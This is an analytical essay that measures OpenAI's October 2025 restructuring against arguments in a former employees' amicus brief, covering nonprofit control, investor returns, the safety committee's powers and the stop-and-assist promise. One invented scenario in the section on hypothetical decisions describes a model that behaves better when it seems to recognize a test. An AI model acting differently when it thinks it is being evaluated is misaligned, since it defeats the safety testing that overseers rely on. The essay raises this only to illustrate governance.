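# OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization measured against the former employees' amicus brief

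## What the former employees asked for

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In December 2024 it proposed to take control away from the nonprofit, and in April 2025 twelve former employees asked a federal court to consider their arguments against the plan. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI instead completed a recapitalization, a restructuring of its ownership, on conditions it had negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, now runs the business, and the original nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints that company's directors. The former employees' arguments provide a standard for judging this restructuring.

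### The structure they wanted to protect

OpenAI's founders wanted a lab that did not have to earn a return. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that donors gave the lab $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk. OpenAI later stated its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

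By 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. So they created a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors and employees could earn. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money (OpenAI, 2019), so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion, and everything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the subsidiary's duty to the Charter, OpenAI's published principles for pursuing its mission, came before their own financial stake. Only a minority of the board could hold such stakes, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

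The December 2024 plan would have undone most of this. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, whose directors must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects. In OpenAI's words, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares, hire its own staff and do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors would supply as much capital as it now needed only in exchange for ordinary shares, and that the old structure did not let the board directly consider those investors' interests. OpenAI also had to finish the change by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure*.

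### The brief and its signatories

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a rival company, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring before trial because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win (Fortune, 2025). She still had to rule on OpenAI's motions to dismiss. A motion to dismiss asks a judge to throw out claims at the start because the alleged facts, even if true, would not amount to a legal wrong.

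On 11 April 2025, the former employees asked to file an amicus brief. An amicus, or "friend of the court", is someone outside a lawsuit who offers the judge information or argument, usually with the judge's permission. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, filed the request along with the proposed brief. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, lists the twelve: Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Steven Adler, Girish Sastry, Gretchen Krueger, Richard Ngo, Todor Markov, Jeffrey Wu, Carroll Wainwright, Neil Chowdhury and Rosemary Campbell. Most had worked on AI safety, alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or policy. They worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024.

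The brief's formal purpose was only to support Musk's opposition to the motions to dismiss, so the twelve former employees argued against one plan and did not give the court a numbered list of conditions for a better one. Each test below states what would have to hold to prevent a problem they predicted. The tests are based on press reports and a letter from OpenAI's lawyers, all of which quote the brief, rather than on the brief itself, so some of its arguments may be missing.

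1. The nonprofit keeps control of the company.
2. Safety and broad benefit come before financial gain.
3. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first, and to help it, stays credible.
4. The power and the gains of AGI do not end up concentrated among shareholders.

### The reasoning behind each test

Control came first because the other arguments depended on it. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) quotes the twelve as writing that if the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, it would "fundamentally violate its mission". The nonprofit would lose oversight of the entity developing the technology.

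Much of their evidence was about recruiting. OpenAI's executives had repeatedly told staff that nonprofit control was essential to the mission, and had used it to attract people who worried about AI safety. Some recruits turned down Google or Anthropic because of it, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. This history made it awkward for OpenAI's leaders to now treat nonprofit control as an obstacle to fundraising. It also showed that people had relied on the promise, so breaking it would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", as quoted in NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform*. It is weaker evidence on whether nonprofit control had ever made OpenAI's models safer, which matters more to outsiders.

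The press reports don't settle how much control would have satisfied the twelve. On a weak reading, a nonprofit that can appoint and remove the company's directors still has a "controlling role". On a strong reading, the twelve were defending the arrangement they had worked under, in which the nonprofit's own board controlled the business and had no obligation to investors that could take priority over the mission. I think the strong reading fits the brief better, since the twelve praised that arrangement at length and proposed no substitute. But in the sentence that the newspapers quoted, they condemned only the loss of control, and a plan could satisfy the weak reading without satisfying the strong one.

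The twelve former employees wanted the nonprofit to keep control so that OpenAI would put safety and broad benefit ahead of short-term financial gains. At an all-hands meeting in late 2020, Altman had told staff that the nonprofit's oversight was critical to those priorities, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025). The former employees warned that a company free of the nonprofit would have reason to cut corners on safety work. The law gives this worry some support. Suppose a safety team wants to hold back a model for three months, which would cost investors a billion dollars. Under the 2019 papers, the investors had accepted in advance that the mission outranked their returns. The directors of an ordinary PBC would have to take the investors' loss into account.

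The promise in the third test comes from the Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The promise is meant to prevent a late-stage race that leaves no time for safety precautions. Keeping it could be ruinous for investors, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 when it said it was willing to merge with such an organization even if investors got nothing. The twelve argued that a company under shareholders' control could no longer credibly make this commitment, because its owners would have every incentive, in words quoted by The Decoder, to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety to do so". Leaving the Charter's wording unchanged would not answer this objection, because the people with the power to keep the promise would also need a reason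 to keep it when it became expensive.

The evidence for the fourth test is the thinnest. Firstpost reports a warning that a for-profit OpenAI might produce powerful AI "concentrated among its shareholders", but gives little of the argument around it. The concern has a basis in the Charter, which commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AGI that harm humanity or concentrate power, and in Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. Altman also told the senators that profits were capped, but none of the press reports describes the twelve as demanding that the caps stay. Losing the caps still counts against OpenAI on this test because it lets shareholders keep more of the gains.

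### Markov's declaration and OpenAI's reply

Todor Markov, one of the twelve and by then a researcher at Anthropic, went further than the joint brief in a separate three-page declaration. He wrote that Altman had lied to employees about agreements that barred departing staff from ever criticizing the company. He concluded from this that OpenAI had used its Charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic people, while the Charter provided "no real check" on the company's growth.

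Markov alone made that charge, and it is in tension with the brief. The twelve argued that nonprofit control was a safeguard worth keeping. If Markov was right about the Charter, part of that safeguard was already ineffective, and a restructuring that kept it would protect rather little. Markov nonetheless wanted the nonprofit to stay in control, and wrote on X that this had "nothing to do with Elon Musk". Markov had no obvious financial motive for the filing either. A large fraction of Markov's savings was in OpenAI equity, as Goldman reported, and a win for Musk could have reduced its value.

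OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. It added that other AI labs also used the PBC structure, including Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked. The reply did not address the complaint that, under the December plan, the nonprofit would survive as a rich shareholder but have no control over the company.

### The open letter

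On 23 April, less than two weeks after the filing, a larger group published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain* (2025), to the two attorneys general. Readers easily confuse it with the brief. Lessig signed it, and so did five of the twelve: Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The other signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and several professors of corporate law.

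These signatories were writing to regulators who could stop the deal, so they set out demands. Two closely match the brief: that profit and the race to AGI rank below the mission, and that the stop-and-assist commitment remain. Others went beyond anything the press reports attribute to the twelve. Not For Private Gain called for investors' profits to stay capped, for the nonprofit or a similar body to own AGI, and for the attorneys general, the directors and parties with a special interest to be able to legally enforce the duty to the mission. It also called for a board with its own staff and budget, and for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring. Seven of the twelve did not sign the letter, so an outcome could fall short of its demands and still satisfy the brief.

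### The refusal and the reversal

On 1 May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, refused permission to file the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues she had to resolve. At that stage she was asking only whether Musk's allegations, if true, would support his claims, so she had little use for further facts from outsiders. She made no finding that the twelve were wrong. In the same order she let Musk's fraud and unjust enrichment claims proceed and dismissed others, including false advertising, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Dodge Musk's Fraud Claims in Restructuring Suit* (2025).

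Four days later OpenAI conceded the main point, announcing in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep control and the for-profit arm would become a PBC beneath it. In the same announcement Altman dropped the capped-profit structure in favor of "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". The new plan was closer to the twelve former employees' position on control, but further from it on who would collect the gains.

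No known source shows that the former employees' brief caused the change. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta. That is an official's account of her own success, but OpenAI had given much the same explanation in May, citing its talks with both offices and adding that it had heard from "civic leaders". The dates are also consistent with this explanation, since Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, six months before the brief. If the former employees had any influence, it seems more likely to have come through the open letter, which went to the officials who could object to the deal, but that is a guess.

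On 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta to answer a petition from a coalition of California nonprofits and labor groups. Their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quoted the twelve former employees' brief, which had called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard", to show that OpenAI had acted properly in creating it. The lawyers promised that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time. They also wrote that those directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, which left the second test unresolved.

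### The verdict

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, after the recapitalization was complete. He wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued after the three-year limit had passed. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), so the verdict did not settle the former employees' argument.

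## Control and ownership after the recapitalization

The recapitalization gave the Foundation a special class of stock, which gives it a say in who runs the company. Ordinary shares determine who gets the money. Test 1, on control, depends mostly on the special stock. Test 4, on the power and gains of AGI, depends on the ordinary shares and on a contract with Microsoft.

### How the Foundation controls the company

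Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI made with the state on 27 October, the Foundation holds the PBC's Class N common stock. As long as it does, its board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, who oversee the business. The Foundation's board can also remove those directors and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, replace them at any time.

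In May 2025 it was still unclear whether the nonprofit would have the power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain, the group behind the April open letter, wrote to the attorneys general on 12 May that OpenAI had reportedly not decided. OpenAI's lawyers promised the power three days later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that Markov had not expected the nonprofit to be able to replace directors at all. The outcome was better than Markov expected, but that does not mean Markov approved of it.

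The Foundation must also give written approval before the PBC can do any of the following:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the part of its certificate of incorporation that states the mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- issue or create other stock that votes in the election of directors, with an exception for Class B stock;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock.

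These approvals prevent the PBC from bypassing the Foundation by, for example, giving Microsoft Class N stock. They do not cover the choice of chief executive, the budget, lobbying or the sale of ordinary shares to new investors.

The exception for Class B stock is hard to interpret. The PBC can authorize more of these shares, and issue them in acquisitions, without the Foundation's approval. An exception would be necessary only if Class B shares carried some vote on directors, yet only the Foundation is supposed to have the power to appoint directors. Zvi instead reads the clause as barring Class B holders from voting. The California memorandum does not define the rights of Class B stock, so it does not settle the question.

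In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman directly. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, dismissing the chief executive requires two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors, according to an expert witness for Musk whose analysis appears in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The PBC had six non-employee directors at the closing, so four votes were enough, one fewer than a simple majority of the eight-person nonprofit board. The more important change is that the Foundation's board, acting as such, no longer makes the decision. If the PBC's directors refused to dismiss a chief executive, the Foundation would have to replace enough of them first, which could matter in an emergency.

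### How the Foundation could lose control

The California memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. If it did, the Foundation would lose its powers of appointment and approval. The board would still owe a legal duty to the mission. It would also have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, which probably includes giving up the stock, although the memorandum does not mention that case.

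Other shareholders also have some power to remove directors. The memorandum calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but does not use that word for its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), citing the PBC's certificate, says that shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months.

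The larger the Foundation's stake, the harder such a vote would be to win. Suppose that every share has one vote and that the Foundation opposes the removal. If the Foundation holds a fraction *f* of the shares, removal requires the votes of (2/3) ÷ (1 − *f*) of the other shares. At the closing the Foundation held 26%, so holders of about 90% of the other shares would have had to vote for removal. If its stake fell to 20%, the figure would be about 83%. With more than a third of the shares, the Foundation could block any removal alone.

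Microsoft held about 27% at the closing, so a removal the Foundation opposed could not have passed without Microsoft's support either. These figures could change if some shares carry more votes than others. The certificate provides for several classes of stock, as Donovan notes in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*.

Even if investors voted to remove a director, they could not choose the replacement. With seven directors on the PBC's board, they could remove two in a year, and the Foundation would fill both seats. The greater danger is that directors who expect to be removed for putting the mission first might become more cautious about doing so. Not For Private Gain concluded that any such power weakens the Foundation's control, although the one-third limit prevents gross abuse.

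A hostile shareholder vote therefore seems a smaller threat than the overlap between the two boards. At the closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board, which the Foundation was supposed to supervise. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. If the other seven approved a profitable decision that damaged the mission, they would have to decide, as Foundation directors, whether to remove themselves from the PBC's board.

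OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards by saying it avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. The attorneys general required two modest corrections, which were annual training for directors on both boards about their separate duties and, within a year, a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. On an eight-person board, six directors would still serve on both.

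Not For Private Gain argued that if those directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power over the board would be "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. It would instead protect the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group noted that the Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid from Musk.

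The rule on independence has a related gap, because the PBC's own board decides which directors meet it. Most of the directors must be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. Not For Private Gain (2026) lists commercial ties for several directors who were on the board at the closing. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. Under a strict standard that disqualified these three and Altman, only three of the seven directors would have been independent.

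### Who owns the company

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held about 26% of the PBC, worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth much more than the roughly $30 billion that the press had reported in January 2025.

The Foundation's stake has since become more valuable but probably smaller as a percentage. The New York Times obtained a tax filing that valued the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion as of 31 December 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That total includes $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares.

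In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion, if all of that money bought new shares. At that level, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 86% of the other shares, again assuming one vote per share. The Foundation's percentage stake could fall further if the PBC sold new shares in a stock-market listing, which Altman called "the most likely path" in a call reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

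The rights to further shares are presumably the warrant the Foundation received in the recapitalization. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a set price. This one pays off only if the PBC's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and OpenAI says the Foundation will receive more equity the further the price exceeds that level.

If the warrant covers *N* shares and the Foundation takes its profit in stock instead of paying cash for the shares, it would receive about an eleventh of *N* at 11 times the starting price and half of *N* at 20 times. OpenAI did not disclose *N* when it announced the deal. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the 15-year deadline gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed when the public might be better off with caution.

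### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly had a direct stake of only about 2% but was entitled to all profits above the caps. The recapitalization replaced that entitlement with a share of all profits. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, and worse if OpenAI becomes enormously profitable.

Suppose total profits paid out are *V* and the most that investors could have received under the caps is *C*. Once profits exceeded the caps, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C*. It now receives 0.26*V*, ignoring the warrant and later dilution. The two amounts are equal when *V* is about 1.35 times *C*, and above that point the nonprofit receives less than it would have under the caps.

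The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated *C* at about $272 billion, which Zvi considers too low. Investors have also put in more money since. The table therefore includes an arbitrary higher figure of $1 trillion.

| Total profits paid out | Old structure, caps total $272 billion | Old structure, caps total $1 trillion | 26% stake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
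| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

*The table leaves out the nonprofit's old direct stake of about 2%.*

The warrant would do little to close the gap in the last row. Five trillion dollars is about ten times the PBC's valuation at closing, roughly where the warrant starts to pay. The warrant could narrow the gap a great deal at higher valuations, but nobody can say how much without knowing the number of shares and the exact price. A full comparison would also need the caps that applied to each group of investors and OpenAI's financial projections, and OpenAI had published neither when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal.

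OpenAI argued in May 2025 that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition makes huge profits less likely for any one company. But if the caps were unlikely to be reached, investors would have lost little by keeping them.

A better argument for the change is that the nonprofit's claim on AGI profits was worthless if OpenAI could not raise enough money to build AGI. *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument and calls the outcome probably about the best possible, given that some conversion was going to happen. Zvi replies that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors without removing the caps on money it had already received. His reply is persuasive about the early investors, though they may have had enough bargaining power to get their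 caps removed anyway.

### Who governs AGI

The nonprofit also lost a special claim on OpenAI's technology. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Altman said that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's license did not cover AGI, so OpenAI could have built AGI and decided not to sell it if that seemed best for humanity.

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and include models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if AGI is verified, as Fortune (2025) reported. An independent panel of experts must now confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. This prevents OpenAI from declaring AGI merely to escape its obligations to Microsoft, but it gives the Foundation no authority over what happens after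 a declaration.

The Foundation keeps its power over the PBC's directors, and its committee can still halt a release on safety grounds. Neither power replaces the old reservation, because a model could be safe to release and still give its owners enormous economic power, the kind of outcome the fourth test concerns. Not For Private Gain called the change "a poignant loss" but conceded that nonprofit governance of AGI would have been hard to combine with a stock-market listing.

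### Whether the nonprofit is really in control

OpenAI maintains that nothing essential has changed. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit" and that the new structure has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The comparison with competitors has some merit. The Foundation appoints all of the PBC's directors, whereas the trust that oversees Anthropic was at the time due to appoint a majority of that company's. But the twelve former employees were comparing OpenAI's governance with what it had been before.

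Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Zvi, who quotes him, considers the board captured by Altman but thought the new control rights were about as good as a conversion could offer. The firing of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample to Weissman's claim, but the aftermath supports his skepticism, because Altman soon returned and most of the board was replaced. Formal control had not been enough without the support of employees and investors. This was true under the structure that the twelve former employees wanted to protect, so it is a weak argument that the recapitalization made things worse.

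Not For Private Gain took a position between these two. Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, wrote its November 2025 statement with Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Nathan Calvin, who came from two advocacy groups. None of the four was among the twelve. They judged the outcome "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the December plan. They thought the nonprofit had gone from managing the business to controlling only safety decisions and the choice of directors. This is the most convincing of the three judgments because it takes account of the Foundation's legal powers without assuming that the overlapping board will use them.

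The recapitalization passes test 1 under the weak reading of the brief, because the Foundation appoints every director of the PBC, can remove any of them, and cannot lose these powers without its consent. It fails under the strong reading, because the nonprofit's board no longer runs the business itself and the PBC's directors can weigh investors' interests in most decisions.

The recapitalization fails test 4. Investors and employees own about three-quarters of the company with no limit on their returns, and the nonprofit no longer has a reserved right to govern AGI. The Foundation's stake makes it one of the richest charities in the world. But if AGI proves as profitable as OpenAI's founders expected, shareholders will keep a far larger part of the gains than the old structure allowed, unless the warrant's undisclosed terms are extremely favorable to the Foundation.

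## Safety conditions and who can enforce them

The PBC's directors can weigh investors' interests in most decisions, but not in decisions about safety and security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both made that exception a condition of the deal. California Attorney General Bonta promised in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that "safety will be prioritized". Test 2, on putting safety and broad benefit ahead of financial gain, depends largely on how much the exception covers. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first, the subject of Test 3, has much weaker legal support.

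### The mission-only rule

The directors of an ordinary PBC have wide discretion in balancing profit against the company's public purpose. Delaware law lets them choose profit when the two conflict, even if a nonprofit appointed them, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*.

Paragraph 8 of the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General requires the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, to include a rule for "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On those issues, the board may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain confirmed that the certificate includes the rule.

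In the earlier example of a safety team that wants to hold back a model for three months, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the billion dollars that the delay would cost investors. On paper, this rule is stricter than the 2019 arrangement, which ranked the mission above investors' returns but did not forbid the board from considering them.

The weak point is that directors must consider only the mission, which is broader than safety. A director could sincerely argue that releasing a risky model would benefit humanity because it would speed up medical research or keep OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival. The Charter even lists "technical leadership" among its principles. Directors could also justify considering money, since OpenAI needs revenue to pursue the mission. A court would struggle to distinguish a director who believed such an argument from one who used it as a pretext.

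Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its tax filings. This has little direct legal effect here, because the memorandum defines the mission by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Department of Justice described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. Still, a director who wanted to favor speed might find the newer wording useful.

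### The Safety and Security Committee

At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) set it up in May 2024, and Altman was one of the directors who led it. That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight committee, chaired by Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman was not on the new list of members. The committee would, "along with the full board", oversee model launches and have the authority to delay them.

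At that time the nonprofit's board managed the whole business, so its committee could give orders to the people who built the models. The recapitalization gave the business a separate board, and the committee needed a new source of authority over it. Paragraphs 9 to 11 of the California memorandum provide one:

- The committee stays part of the Foundation. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give it an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.
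- The chair cannot sit on the PBC's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety.
- The committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model falls within the applicable risk thresholds.

The thresholds are presumably those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. Managers therefore cannot overrule the committee by showing that a model passed the company's tests. The memorandum is clearer than the 2024 announcement, which left open whether the committee could delay a release without the rest of the board.

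The limits of these powers are much harder to establish because the two documents that define them are not public. One is a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI's announcement. The memorandum quotes only one phrase from it, about "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" for developing and deploying models. The other is the contract. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but outsiders do not know what that practice was. Not For Private Gain says that by September 2026 OpenAI had still not explained how it interprets "safety and security".

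Without the contract, it is unclear whether the PBC needs the committee's approval before each release or the committee only has a power to object. "Effective approval right" could describe either arrangement. If the committee does nothing, the PBC can't release the model under the first arrangement but can under the second, and for a committee of part-time directors that difference could be large.

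Only the chair of the Safety and Security Committee has to stay off the PBC's board. The three other members OpenAI named in September 2024, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all sat on both the nonprofit's and the PBC's boards at the closing. The chair's access to information depends on what reaches the PBC's board, so he has no automatic right to hear about a problem that managers don't report to that board.

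The Foundation could close some of that gap by asking the PBC for help. The PBC must give it reasonable access to employees, research and models free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could in principle get its own engineers this way. No clause in the memorandum sets a minimum staff for the committee, so *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, goes too far when it describes the memorandum as requiring the Foundation to staff the committee properly.

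The Foundation's board might also be able to weaken the committee. The board must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but does not need California's permission. The attorney general could object that paragraph 9 guarantees the powers granted in the 2024 consent, though the notice requirement seems to imply those powers can change.

### Three hypothetical decisions

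The wording is easier to assess against particular decisions. The three in this table are invented.

| Decision | Mission-only rule | Committee's approval right |
|---|---|---|
| Release a profitable model that meets the risk thresholds but worries the committee | Clearly applies | Clearly applies |
| Run a dangerous experiment on an unreleased model | Clearly applies, if the decision reaches the board | Arguably applies |
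| Lobby against an AI safety law | Arguably applies | Does not apply |

Suppose a new model would earn $5 billion in its first year. It meets every threshold, but it behaves better when it appears to recognize a test, and the committee wants another two months to find out why. Paragraph 11 was written for this situation. The committee can halt the release, and the PBC's directors cannot object that the delay would cost too much, though they could object that it would hurt people who need the model.

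In the second case, researchers want to train a model to break into computer systems and test it on a network that is poorly isolated from the internet. The mission-only rule has no exception for unreleased models, so it would govern any decision the PBC's directors made about the experiment. But the rule binds directors, and a research manager might approve the experiment without telling them.

The approval right is less certain here. The committee's authority covers model "development" as well as deployment, and it can require measures short of halting a release, such as a better-isolated network. But overseeing "processes and practices" could mean approving general rules for experiments rather than each experiment. The only practice OpenAI described publicly in 2024 was oversight of launches, including briefings before major releases and monitoring afterward. A committee that could act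 only at release could not prevent harm during training or testing.

The safety conditions are weakest on lobbying. Suppose a state bill would require outside audits of powerful models, and the PBC plans to spend $20 million to defeat it. One could argue that a law about the safety of OpenAI's models is a safety issue "related to the OpenAI enterprise", so the directors could not consider the savings to shareholders. But the directors could reply that the rule covers OpenAI's own safety decisions, not its politics. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. The approval right would not apply, because a political campaign is not part of developing or deploying a model.

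### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's December 2024 plan did not mention the Charter. The attorneys general required the PBC to publish it, and Not For Private Gain quotes an interview with a lawyer in the Delaware office calling this requirement "one of the key concessions that we got". The Charter still contains the stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI would work out the specifics when the time came, but a typical trigger might be a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" (quoted in Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*).

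Under paragraph 4 of the California memorandum, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". This wording expressly requires the PBC to publish the Charter but only implies a duty to follow its principles. The Delaware Department of Justice is more direct, and its summary lists the PBC's use of those principles among OpenAI's commitments. But the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

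The Charter is also easier to change than the mission. The Foundation has to approve any change to the PBC's mission and give California 21 days' notice first. The memorandum does not protect the Charter this way, and the Charter is a page on OpenAI's website. If OpenAI deleted the promise, the attorney general could argue that the agreement refers to the Charter as it stood in October 2025, but the memorandum does not settle the point.

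The mission-only rule may better support the promise. The promise is meant to prevent a reckless late race, so deciding whether to keep it looks like a safety issue. If a court agreed, the directors would have to ignore even enormous losses to shareholders. OpenAI could answer that leaving a market is a business decision. Or its directors could simply conclude that the rival was not "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious" enough, and so avoid the promise without technically breaking it.

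The former employees argued that a company under shareholders' control would have every incentive to race. The recapitalization addresses part of this argument, since ordinary shareholders do not appoint the directors. But it also gives investors and the Foundation more to lose if the company keeps the promise, because investors' returns are now unlimited and much of the Foundation's wealth depends on the company's success. OpenAI acknowledged in 2019 that keeping the promise could leave investors with nothing, but the California memorandum does not require new investors to accept that risk.

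OpenAI's later statements have not made the promise more credible. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This allows for a joint pause but does not commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first.

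Desmarais went too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, because Not For Private Gain found the original Charter still on OpenAI's website in September 2026. But in June OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guided its work, although it had told the attorneys general that the PBC would use the Charter's principles. Not For Private Gain found little public indication of how OpenAI now regards the promise to step aside.

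### What the attorneys general can do

California can enforce the memorandum as a contract. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears any disputes, and OpenAI cannot withdraw unless the attorney general agrees in writing. The memorandum sets no fines, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy. The attorney general also relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and reserved all rights, so the state may be able to reopen the matter if OpenAI misled it.

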